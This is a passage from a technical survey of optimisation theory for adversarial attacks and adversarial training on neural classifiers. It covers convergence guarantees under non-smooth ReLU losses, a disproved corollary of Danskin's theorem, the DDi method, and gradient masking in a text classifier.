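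The evidence for this explanation is accuracy under attacks that follow the gradient. The gradient does not show when a routing jump is near, so these attacks crossed routing boundaries by accident and did not search for the ones with large jumps. The paper also tested attacks on the auxiliary loss that spreads images evenly over the experts. These were meant to overload some experts, but they gave the attacker no significant advantage. Finite differences would be a more direct test, because they include the change in loss caused by switching experts.

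The paper's theoretical argument for routed models does not address the jumps either. It fixes in advance which expert handles each input and assumes every expert is linear. If the data fall into $E$ mutually perpendicular groups with one expert for each, the experts can be less sensitive to their inputs than a single linear model by a factor of up to $\sqrt{E}$. If the groups overlap, the advantage shrinks and can reverse.

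Several more recent papers cover ways to make routed models robust. *Robust Experts* (2025) studies adversarial training of convolutional networks with sparse expert layers, and *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) proposes a defence that uses two models. *Divided We Fall* (2025) combines adversarial training with a soft gate. If the gate gives every expert some weight, an attacker can use the gate's gradient as usual.

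## What can be proved about the attacker's search

If the loss is smooth, gradient ascent provably approaches a stationary point, and there is a known bound on the number of steps this takes. At a stationary point, the gradient gives no permitted direction that raises the loss. The proof fails if the loss has kinks. Weaker guarantees still hold for ReLU networks, but none of them ensures that the attack finds the highest loss within the attacker's limits. For networks with random weights, however, a single gradient step provably finds an adversarial input in most cases.

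### The ascent lemma

Suppose the gradient of the loss $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and an attacker moves from $x$ to $x+d$. The change in the loss is the slope added up along the way:

$$F(x+d)-F(x)=\int_0^1\nabla F(x+sd)\cdot d\;ds.$$

After a fraction $s$ of the move, the gradient differs from $\nabla F(x)$ by at most $Ls\|d\|$, so the slope is at most $Ls\|d\|^2$ below its starting value. Integrating over $s$ gives the ascent lemma:

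$$F(x+d)\ge F(x)+\nabla F(x)\cdot d-\tfrac L2\|d\|^2.$$

Textbooks usually state this inequality for minimisation and call it the descent lemma. With the step $d=\nabla F(x)/L$, the middle term is $\|\nabla F(x)\|^2/L$ and the last term subtracts half of that, so the loss rises by at least $\|\nabla F(x)\|^2/(2L)$.

These gains cannot continue forever. If the loss can rise by at most $R$ above its starting value, the gains over $T$ steps add up to at most $R$, so at least one of the gradients must satisfy

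$$\|\nabla F(x_t)\|\le\sqrt{2LR/T}.$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. If the attacker projects each step back into the allowed set, each step raises the loss by at least $L/2$ times the squared length of the move after projection. These moves must then shrink towards zero, which happens only near points where the loss has no positive slope in any permitted direction.

A stationary point can still be a poor local maximum, or even a saddle or a minimum. Very slightly rounding the kinks of the nine-kink loss makes it smooth, but an attacker who takes short steps still moves left and misses the higher loss on the right.

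The lemma also guarantees less for PGD than for gradient ascent, because PGD's sign step does not shorten as the gradient shrinks. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) points out that the sign step is steepest ascent when step size is measured by the largest change to any pixel. A sign step of size $\alpha$ on $d$ pixel values raises a smooth loss by at least $\alpha\|\nabla F\|_1-\tfrac12L\alpha^2d$, ignoring the projection. This bound is positive only while the average absolute partial derivative exceeds $L\alpha/2$. Below that, PGD with a fixed step can move back and forth even if the loss has no kinks.

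### What fails at a kink

The loss $F(x)=-|x|$ has its maximum at zero. From $x=0.006$, an attacker with a fixed step of 0.02 moves to −0.014, then back to 0.006, and so on forever. No finite $L$ exists for this loss, so the lemma gives no safe step size. The gradient's length is 1 whether the attacker is 1 or one millionth away from the maximum, so an attack cannot use a small gradient as its signal to stop.

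Only kinks where the slope falls cause this problem. The lemma requires that the loss not fall too far below the linear prediction, and a kink where the slope rises lifts the loss above that prediction. The lemma holds whenever $F(x)+\tfrac L2\|x\|^2$ is convex, however many kinks $F$ has. For example, the output of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no negative output weights is convex in the input. For such an output, the lemma holds with $L=0$, and a step of any length gains at least what the gradient predicts. Trained networks normally have weights of both signs, so they also have kinks where the slope falls.

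Part of the argument still holds under the weaker smoothness condition from the background section, which lets the gradient change by up to $L$ times the distance plus a constant $C$. Repeating the derivation subtracts a further $C\|d\|$ from the right-hand side of the lemma. The best guaranteed gain is then $(\|\nabla F\|-C)^2/(2L)$ when the gradient is longer than $C$, and zero otherwise. For $-|x|$, the gradient has length 1 but $C$ must be at least 2, so the lemma still guarantees no gain.

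### Attack analyses that assume smoothness

Chen and colleagues replace PGD's projection with the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step, the attack finds the corner of the allowed set that the current gradient favours, which is $x_0+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla F)$ for an original image $x_0$, and moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it. With one step and $\gamma=1$, this is FGSM. They measure progress by the Frank-Wolfe gap,

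$$\mathrm{gap}(x)=\max_{x'\in S}\nabla F(x)\cdot(x'-x),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed images. The gap is never negative. With a limit on each pixel, it is zero exactly when every pixel with a non-zero partial derivative has reached its limit in the favoured direction.

Without the momentum term that Chen and colleagues add, the ascent lemma gives a gain of at least $\gamma\,\mathrm{gap}(x)-\tfrac12L\gamma^2D^2$ per step, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two allowed images. The smallest gap over $T$ steps is therefore at most $D\sqrt{2LR/T}$ with the best fixed $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues prove the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate with momentum. The guarantee is loose even when its assumption holds. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, $D$ is about 3.5, so if $L=1$ and the loss can rise by 2, bringing the gap down to 0.1 could take about 4,800 steps, far more than the 100 that Auto-PGD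 uses.

Chen and colleagues concede that deep networks are not smooth in general, but cite evidence that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Batch normalisation cannot remove the kinks an attacker meets, because it is an affine function at inference. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that adversarial training makes the loss landscape much smoother, which can shrink the jumps without eliminating them. It also cites a faster rate of $1/T$ for smooth losses on strongly convex sets. That rate applies to a limit on Euclidean length but not to a limit per pixel, because the allowed set is then a box, whose flat sides prevent it from being strongly convex.

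*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) studies an attacker who sees only the predicted label. The attacker estimates the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary from the labels of noisy copies of an image. The convergence theorem makes the same assumption, that the underlying score difference has a Lipschitz gradient. Where a kink crosses the boundary, the boundary bends sharply and has no single perpendicular direction.

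Zou and colleagues use smoothness to limit how much an attacker can gain. For PGD with steps of Euclidean length at most $\alpha$ and gradients $g_t$, they prove that

$$F(x_\tau)-F(x_0)\le\alpha\sum_{t<\tau}\|g_t\|+\tfrac12L\alpha^2\tau.$$

They use this bound to explain why PGD does poorly against classifiers trained with rewards, which have smaller gradients. However, one architecture they test, ResNet-18, contains ReLU units. A kink just ahead of the attacker's current point can add up to $j\alpha$ to the gain from one step, where $j$ is the length of the gradient jump. The bound's last term covers this only if $L\ge2j/\alpha$, so the required $L$ grows as the steps get shorter.

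Their second bound still holds when the network has kinks, because it assumes only that the correct class's lead over the others is Lipschitz, so the lead can fall by at most a constant times the distance moved. But both bounds describe one path taken by one attack, and another attack may do better. Their six-layer network trained with rewards lost almost all of the advantage it had under PGD when it was attacked with Auto-PGD. Its accuracy was 16.71%, compared with 15.42% for the ordinary network.

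*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a similar bound for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. If the gradient with respect to one colour pixel is Lipschitz with constant $\lambda$, the linear prediction for changing that pixel is wrong by at most $1.5\lambda$. The paper measures the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the margin, but does not estimate $\lambda$. About 1,000 steps into the 10,000-step attack, this correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. A bound that depends on local curvature therefore guarantees little for such large changes.

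An attack that checks the true loss and accepts only improvements is guaranteed not to end up worse than it started, even if the loss isn't smooth. The paper illustrates the value of this acceptance rule with a simplified model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and the attacker, who may change 20, needs at least ten helpful ones. Swapping random pixels and keeping only improvements succeeds in about 300 steps on average. If the gradient is uninformative and the attack accepts every change, at most one set of pixels in about 70 million succeeds. In the real experiments, removing the acceptance rule left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images correctly classified.

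### Subgradient methods on tame functions

Shrinking the steps restores convergence at kinks. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy, Kakade and Lee, 2018) proves this for subgradient methods on tame functions, a class that includes the losses of ReLU networks. A subgradient method follows any element of the Clarke subdifferential, the set that replaces the gradient at a kink. Tame functions can have kinks, but not pathologies such as infinitely many oscillations in a bounded region.

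The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the method can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum. Steps of $1/t$ satisfy both conditions. If the iterates stay bounded, every point they approach repeatedly is Clarke stationary, meaning that the Clarke subdifferential there contains zero. If the perturbation is limited, the corresponding condition also accounts for the boundary of the allowed set.

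For $-|x|$, the method converges to the maximum at zero. But zero is also Clarke stationary for $|x|$, where it is the worst point for an attacker. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a local maximum, and it does not bound the number of steps needed to get close to a stationary point. It also does not cover PGD with a fixed step size or with sign steps. If an attack halves its step size at regular intervals, the sum of its steps is finite, so it can stop moving before it reaches a stationary point.

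### Goldstein stationarity

*Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proves that a method with access only to values and gradients cannot guarantee a nearly stationary point in any finite number of steps. To illustrate, the loss $-|x-a|$ has a gradient of 1 or −1 everywhere except at $a$, so a method that comes extremely close to $a$ still gets a gradient of length 1. Function values would reveal $a$ in this example, but a more complicated function can have kinks between the evaluated points that the values and gradients there do not reveal. The result does not rule out attacks that use more information, such as the search through linear regions, which uses the weights to locate each border.

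Zhang and colleagues therefore use a weaker target that builds on an idea of Goldstein's. A point $x$ is $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-stationary if some weighted average of gradients at points within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. For $-|x|$, every point closer than $\delta$ to the maximum meets this condition with $\varepsilon=0$, because the gradients on either side of the maximum, 1 and −1, average to zero. The attacker can use this test to detect that it is near the maximum, which it cannot do from the gradient at a single point.

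Their method needs a number of gradients proportional to

$$\frac{RG^2}{\delta\varepsilon^3},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $G$ is the greatest length of the gradient. The number of pixels does not appear. For $R=2$, $G=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.43$, the length of one attack step of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 4,700 before constants and logarithms. The analysis has no perturbation limit, so an attack would need a constrained version.

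A $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-stationary point need not be near any stationary point. Consider a loss with a bent ridge,

$$F=x_2-|x_1-h(x_2)|,\qquad h(x_2)=1.2\max(0,\;|x_2|-0.01).$$

Along the ridge, where $x_1=h(x_2)$, the loss equals $x_2$, so an attacker can raise it without limit by increasing $x_2$. Within a distance of 0.011 from the origin, the gradient takes the values $(1,-0.2)$, $(-1,-0.2)$, $(1,2.2)$ and $(-1,2.2)$. These average to zero when the first two have weight 11/24 each and the others 1/24 each, so the origin is $(0.011,0)$-stationary. But at every point in the plane, every vector in the Clarke subdifferential has length at least 0.34, so the loss has no stationary point.

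### Testing whether a point is stationary

If no unit is at its threshold, the attacker can tell from a single gradient whether a point is stationary. But if $m$ units are at their thresholds, up to $2^m$ linear regions can meet there, and any of them may contain a direction that raises the loss. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) proves that testing a form of approximate stationarity for piecewise linear functions is co-NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every case unless P equals NP.

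Tian and So's paper is about training, but ReLU networks can also compute such functions of their inputs, so the difficulty extends to attacks. The difficulty matters because a piecewise linear loss can reach an isolated maximum only at a corner. With $d$ pixel values, at least $d$ borders must meet there, counting both kinks and the perturbation limits. However, the result concerns the worst case. Tian and So also give a practical test for networks with one hidden layer. The test is reliable close enough to a stationary point if a further condition holds.

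### The cost of smoothing the kinks away

An attacker could instead replace ReLU with softplus and apply the ascent lemma to the smoothed network. With sharpness $b$, softplus is

$$\frac{\log(1+e^{bz})}{b}.$$

Softplus differs from ReLU most at $z=0$, where ReLU is zero and softplus is $\ln2/b$. Its slope is $\sigma(bz)$, whose derivative $b\,\sigma(bz)(1-\sigma(bz))$ is greatest at zero, where it equals $b/4$. The next table shows the trade-off for a single unit. The last column is $1/L$, which is multiplied by the gradient to get the step in the ascent lemma.

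| Sharpness $b$ | Greatest error | Greatest curvature, $L$ | $1/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 69 | 0.010 | 17 | 0.058 |
| 693 | 0.001 | 173 | 0.0058 |

The error multiplied by the curvature is always $\ln2/4$, or about 0.17, so making one ten times smaller makes the other ten times larger. Max-pooling over four entries has a similar smooth version, $\tfrac1b\log\sum_ie^{bz_i}$, with an error of up to $\ln4/b$, twice that of softplus.

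The bound on the number of steps is much larger for a whole layer. If unit $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weight $v_j$, the error in the output of a network with one hidden layer is at most $\tfrac{\ln2}{b}\sum_j|v_j|$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the network's gradient is at most $\tfrac b4\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|^2$. Suppose there are 1,000 units with $\|w_j\|=1$ and $|v_j|=1/\sqrt{1000}$. To guarantee an output error of at most 0.01, $b$ must be about 2,200, which gives a bound on $L$ of about 17,000. If the output can rise by 2, the ascent lemma then guarantees a gradient with norm at most 0.1 within about 7 million steps.

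These bounds are pessimistic because they assume that every unit is at its threshold and that all the errors have the same sign, whereas real errors partly cancel. They still explain why smoothing does not turn the theory for smooth losses into a useful guarantee for ReLU networks.

### Solvers for non-smooth attack problems

General-purpose solvers for constrained problems, such as IPOPT and Knitro, are designed for functions with continuous derivatives. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the solver PyGRANSO, which requires functions to be differentiable only almost everywhere. PyGRANSO uses past gradients to estimate curvature and chooses each step size by a line search, which tries different lengths until one makes enough progress.

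PyGRANSO also checks the quality of its answer. It stops when both constraint violation and an estimate of stationarity fall below set tolerances, which are 0.01 in these experiments. The estimate is based on gradient sampling, which combines gradients from nearby points, much as Goldstein's definition does. If the solver reaches its iteration limit first, the user knows that the answer may be unfinished. Liang and colleagues speed up the solver by combining the thousands of constraints on individual pixels into one.

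Their results suggest that standard attacks often stop too early. They ran Auto-PGD and FAB, another attack in AutoAttack, for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 iterations on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The attacks often found their best value after AutoAttack's default limit, and the number of iterations needed to reach it varied widely between images. Even the longer limits may have been too short. But a higher loss does not always change the predicted class, so these late improvements may not lower robust accuracy.

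The adapted solver performs about as well as AutoAttack for three standard measures of distance and also handles measures for which projection has no simple formula. Its stopping test can show that the attacker has probably reached a stationary point, but it cannot rule out a stronger perturbation.

### Random ReLU networks

Two theorems guarantee that an attack succeeds despite the kinks. They apply to fully connected ReLU networks with one output, no biases and independent, normally distributed weights. The attacker wants to flip the sign of the output $f(x)$ by moving $x$ a small Euclidean distance.

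Without biases, the output is $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$. If the gradient stayed constant, the attacker could bring the output to zero by moving a distance of

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the gradient. With random weights, the gradient points in a random direction, and $|\cos\theta|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 1.8%. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, such a move changes each pixel value by about 0.009, slightly more than 2/255.

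The real gradient jumps many times along the way, so the attacker needs a bound on its total change. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use the inequality

$$|f(x+u)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot u|\le\|u\|\max_{\|v\|\le\|u\|}\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|.$$

No constant $L$ appears. The gradient can jump any number of times, as long as it changes by only a small fraction of its length within the distance the attacker moves.

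The earlier estimates suggest this is plausible. In a network with one wide hidden layer, a move of 1.8% of the image's length switches about 0.6% of the units and changes the gradient by about 11%. A step about 13% longer than the linear prediction would then be enough to flip the sign. The relative change in the gradient falls as $d^{-1/4}$, so the approximation improves as the number of pixels grows.

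The table below compares the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues with an earlier one by Daniely and Schacham (2020) in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*.

| | Daniely and Schacham | Bartlett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | gradient flow, or gradient descent with small enough steps | one gradient step |
| Widths | each layer far narrower than the one before | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest |
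| Depth | fixed | fixed, with larger constants for deeper networks |
| Size of change relative to input | about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors | at most a constant times $1/\sqrt d$ |

The two proofs treat the gradient differently. Daniely and Schacham show that its length stays above a fixed minimum throughout a ball around the input, not that its direction stays nearly constant. Only a few strongly active units can switch off inside the ball, and when each layer is much narrower than the one before, the remaining active units keep the gradient long. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely short. Along its path, the output changes per unit of distance by the length of the gradient, so the output reaches zero before the path leaves the ball, even if the path turns at many kinks.

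A single step follows one fixed direction, so Bartlett and colleagues need the stronger property that the gradient barely changes. They split the change into one term per layer, each containing the units that switched in that layer, multiplied by the weights before and after it. The narrowest layer before a given layer is especially important because the image of the ball of nearby inputs has the fewest dimensions there, which makes it easier to bound the change for all those inputs at once.

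Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. If the depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network is nearly constant, so small changes to the input do not flip the sign of its output.

The width condition in their theorem sounds mild but involves enormous constants. The proof assumes that the smallest of the input dimension and the layer widths is at least

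$$(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}\,\log(1/p),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest of the same dimensions, $p$ is the allowed probability of failure and $C$ is an unspecified constant. If $C$ is at least 1, then even with one hidden layer and $p=0.1$, every layer needs more than $10^{780}$ units. The proof is not meant to find the smallest sufficient width, and the rough estimate above suggests that ordinary widths are enough. Strictly speaking, though, the theorem says nothing about networks of a realistic size.

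Neither theorem covers trained networks. Both proofs rely on independent random weights, whereas training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear at this scale.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers, and 100 units in each hidden layer, to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled every image to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, which sets the scale in the theorems, equaled 1. They then used gradient descent to attack 1,000 images, and for most they found an adversarial input at a distance of a few units. Gradient attacks can therefore succeed at a similar scale after training, but this does not show that the gradient stays nearly constant. In one of the adversarially trained models described earlier, the gradient turned sharply after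 a single PGD step.

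## What can be proved about adversarial training

Adversarial training updates the weights with the gradient of the loss at an adversarial input. Mądry and colleagues justified this with a corollary of Danskin's theorem, but the corollary turned out to be false. Even at an exact worst-case input, a step against this gradient can raise the robust loss, the highest loss within the attacker's limits. This happens because the worst-case input can change abruptly as the weights change, which creates a kink in the robust loss even if the network is smooth. Most convergence proofs avoid the problem with assumptions that ordinary ReLU classifiers do not satisfy.

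### Danskin's theorem and the disputed corollary

For one training image, let $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the loss under a perturbation $\delta$, and let the robust loss be

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta).$$

Danskin's theorem assumes that $S$ is compact and that $g$ has a gradient in the weights that is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. The robust loss then has a slope in every direction $h$, given by

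$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains all the worst-case perturbations. This slope is one-sided: it is the rate of change as the weights start to move from $\theta$ in the direction $h$.

If there is only one worst-case perturbation $\delta^*$, then the gradient of $\varphi$ exists and equals $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. The worst-case perturbation may shift as the weights change, but a small shift near a maximum has no first-order effect on the loss.

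The corollary of Mądry and colleagues states that, even when several perturbations tie for worst, $-\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ is a descent direction for $\varphi$ for any worst-case perturbation $\bar\delta$ with a non-zero gradient. In the proof, they apply the theorem with $h=+\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ and find a slope of at least $\|h\|^2$, so the robust loss rises along the gradient. They conclude that it falls in the opposite direction. That would follow if $\varphi$ were differentiable, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions.

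Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved the corollary and showed that the robust loss can increase whatever the learning rate. One of them gives a short counterexample in a lecture, Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*:

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\theta\delta=|\theta|.$$

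At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ is a worst case. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, so by the corollary, lowering $\theta$ should lower the robust loss. But the robust loss is $|\theta|$, which rises as $\theta$ drops below 0.

### Kinks in a smooth network

Smooth activations remove the kinks that ReLU and max-pooling put in $g$, but not the ones that the maximum over the attacker's perturbations creates. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, by Liu and colleagues, illustrates this with the smooth loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$ and an input $x=1$ that the attacker can change by up to $\epsilon$.

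The worst input is $1+\epsilon$ if $\theta$ is positive and $1-\epsilon$ if it is negative. The slope of the robust loss is therefore $(1-\epsilon)/2$ just below $\theta=0$ and $(1+\epsilon)/2$ just above. For $\epsilon=0.6$, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. For $\epsilon=1.2$, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the robust loss has its minimum at $\theta=0$, where the model's output does not depend on its input. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens to any linear classifier with three or more classes if the attacker's limit is large enough.

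### Two equally bad inputs

In the counterexample $|\theta|$, the weight is already at its best value, so no step could lower the loss. The corollary can also fail when improvement is possible. Suppose a model has two weights, and two adversarial versions of an image have the same loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $(1,0)$ for one version and $(-2,1)$ for the other. The robust loss is the higher of the two losses. The next table gives the rate at which each loss changes for four possible updates.

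| Update direction | First loss | Second loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first gradient, $(-1,0)$ | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Against the second gradient, $(2,-1)$ | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| Against their average, $(0.5,-0.5)$ | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Against the shortest mixture, $(-0.1,-0.3)$ | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The shortest mixture of the two gradients, meaning the shortest vector in their convex hull, is $0.7\,(1,0)+0.3\,(-2,1)=(0.1,0.3)$. In general, if $v$ is the shortest vector in the hull, every gradient $u$ in the hull satisfies $u\cdot v\ge\|v\|^2$, so a step along $-v$ lowers every tied loss at a rate of at least $\|v\|^2$. If $v$ is zero, no direction has a negative slope.

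Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller set $S'$ where the local maximum is the highest point. The update would then lower the loss against an attacker confined to $S'$, but the loss may rise outside $S'$, as the second loss does in the first row.

Repeated updates can still make progress. Suppose both losses are exactly linear, and each update has step size $\eta$ and uses the gradient of whichever loss is currently higher, starting with the first. Measured in units of $\eta$ from its starting value, the robust loss after each of the first ten updates is

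$$2,\;1,\;0,\;1,\;1,\;0,\;0,\;1,\;0,\;-1.$$

The first gradient appears seven times and the second three times, the same proportions as in the shortest mixture. Ten updates of $-\eta(0.1,0.3)$ lead to the same weights. Ordinary adversarial training can therefore produce the right mixture by alternating between the two gradients, although the robust loss often rises along the way. This fits the earlier theorem on subgradient methods, which does not require every step to lower the loss. It may also explain a remark in Cevher's lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

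### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that looks for the shortest mixture. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe the steps:

1. Run PGD from $M$ different starting points to get $M$ adversarial versions of each input in the batch.
2. Compute the average weight gradient over the batch for each of the $M$ versions.
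3. Find the mixture of these $M$ gradients with the smallest length.
4. Scale the mixture to length 1 and step in the opposite direction.

The method takes about $M$ times as much computation as ordinary PGD training, and there may be worst-case inputs that none of the runs finds. It also covers only $M$ combinations of adversarial inputs for the whole batch, while a batch of 128 images with two tied inputs each has $2^{128}$ combinations.

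On CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. Latorre and colleagues limit this claim to networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, the setting that best fits the theory. They also report that PGD training of networks with ReLU and batch normalisation still performs better, and that current theory cannot explain why.

Raina and colleagues also found that when they applied DDi to text classifiers, most of the gain in robustness came from gradient masking. They trained DeBERTa, a transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked it by replacing words. With ordinary training, 20.42% of its predictions stayed correct under the attack. PGD training raised this to 26.70% and DDi to 61.07%.

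Scaling every update to length 1 made the model almost 100% confident in all its predictions, so the attack had almost no change in probability to follow. Raina and colleagues then copied the model, divided the copy's scores by a constant to make its confidence realistic, ran the attack on the copy, and tested the resulting texts on the original. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three methods that scale their updates.

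| Training, with scaled updates | Direct attack | Attack through rescaled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| PGD | 64.45 | 25.20 |
| DDi | 61.07 | 23.08 |

Scaling the updates without DDi produces the same apparent gain, so the gain did not come from a better descent direction. These DDi runs used three PGD steps per adversarial input. With five steps, accuracy through the rescaled copy was 31.08%, with a reported spread of ±4.61 points, so any real advantage is uncertain. The experiments cover only text, so the gains on CIFAR-10 could have a different cause.

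### Allowing for abrupt changes

The usual convergence proofs for training, like the ascent lemma for attacks, need a Lipschitz gradient. Liu and colleagues instead bound how far the gradient of the robust loss can jump. They assume that the weight gradient of $g$ changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ per unit of distance in the weights and $L_{\theta x}$ per unit of distance in the input. Two worst-case inputs are at most $2\epsilon$ apart in the norm that defines the attacker's limit, so

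$$\|\nabla\varphi(\theta_1)-\nabla\varphi(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

This is the weaker smoothness condition from the background section, with $C=2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$. In the example with $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, the weight gradient at $\theta=0$ changes by $\tfrac12$ per unit of $x$, so the condition allows a jump of at most $2\epsilon\times\tfrac12=\epsilon$, which equals the actual jump.

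Under this bound, stochastic gradient descent need not reach a point where the gradient vanishes. Liu and colleagues prove only that after enough steps, and for any $\gamma\ge2$, the probability of a gradient longer than $\gamma\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ is less than

$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}.$$

For $\gamma=10$ this is about 5%, but for $\gamma=2$ it is 100%, so the theorem does not rule out gradients of length $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ persisting forever. ReLU violates the assumption about $L_{\theta\theta}$, but Liu and colleagues argue that their conclusions still hold for it.

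Sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount, can create larger jumps because the set of worst-case pixels can change all at once. Two perturbations that change different sets of 20 pixels in a colour image can be a Euclidean distance of 11 apart. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the distance on CIFAR-10 is at most 3.5. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* finds that the robust loss is rougher for sparse attacks than for attacks under other common limits. It smooths the loss with soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes, and with a training objective that balances clean and robust accuracy.

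Another approach is to argue that kinks matter less as the network gets wider. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) assumes a smooth loss and supports the assumption with proofs that very wide ReLU networks are semi-smooth. In a semi-smooth network, a linear prediction of how a weight update changes the loss has two error terms. One grows with the square of the step, as for a smooth function. The other is proportional to the step, but becomes small relative to the gradient in a very wide network. The weights of such a network barely move from their random starting values during training, so few units switch on or off.

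The semi-smoothness proofs do not fully cover adversarial training. They require networks far wider than those in use, and they concern the loss on fixed training inputs, whereas an attacker chooses new inputs after each update. Greater width also does not prevent ties between worst-case inputs.

### A penalty that leaves one worst case

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove the ties by changing the attacker's problem. Instead of a fixed limit, the attacker pays a penalty that grows with the size of the perturbation. With a squared Euclidean penalty, the robust loss becomes

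$$\psi(\theta)=\max_\delta\Big[g(\theta,\delta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big].$$

Suppose the input gradient of $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L_{xx}$. If $\gamma>L_{xx}$, the penalty curves downwards more strongly than $g$ can curve upwards, so the bracket is strongly concave. It then has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

A small change in the weights now moves the worst-case perturbation only a little. If the weights move by a distance $t$, the input gradient changes by at most $L_{x\theta}t$, and the maximum moves by at most $L_{x\theta}t/(\gamma-L_{xx})$. The gradient of $\psi$ is therefore Lipschitz, with constant

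$$L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}}{\gamma-L_{xx}}.$$

This penalty removes the kink in the $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$ example. As $\theta$ passes through zero, the worst-case perturbation passes through zero too instead of jumping from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and the slope is $\tfrac12$ on both sides.

ReLU networks have no finite $L_{xx}$, so no penalty is large enough to guarantee a single worst perturbation. If $g=|\delta|$, for example, the perturbations $1/\gamma$ and $-1/\gamma$ are equally bad for every $\gamma$. Sinha and colleagues therefore use ELU activations instead.

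The guarantee covers only small perturbations. At the maximum, the input gradient has length $\gamma\|\delta\|$, so if the gradient is never longer than $G$, the perturbation has length at most $G/\gamma$. For the earlier network of 1,000 softplus units, which closely matches its ReLU version, the bounds are $G\approx32$ and $L_{xx}\approx17{,}000$. A penalty large enough to guarantee concavity would keep perturbations shorter than 0.002, whereas changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. The bounds are pessimistic, but they show why smoothing ReLU slightly is not enough.

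### Results for simple models

Adversarial training can fail to converge even if the network has no kinks. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan and colleagues (2023) treat it as a game in which the classifier and the attacker take turns playing their best response. They prove that this process may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

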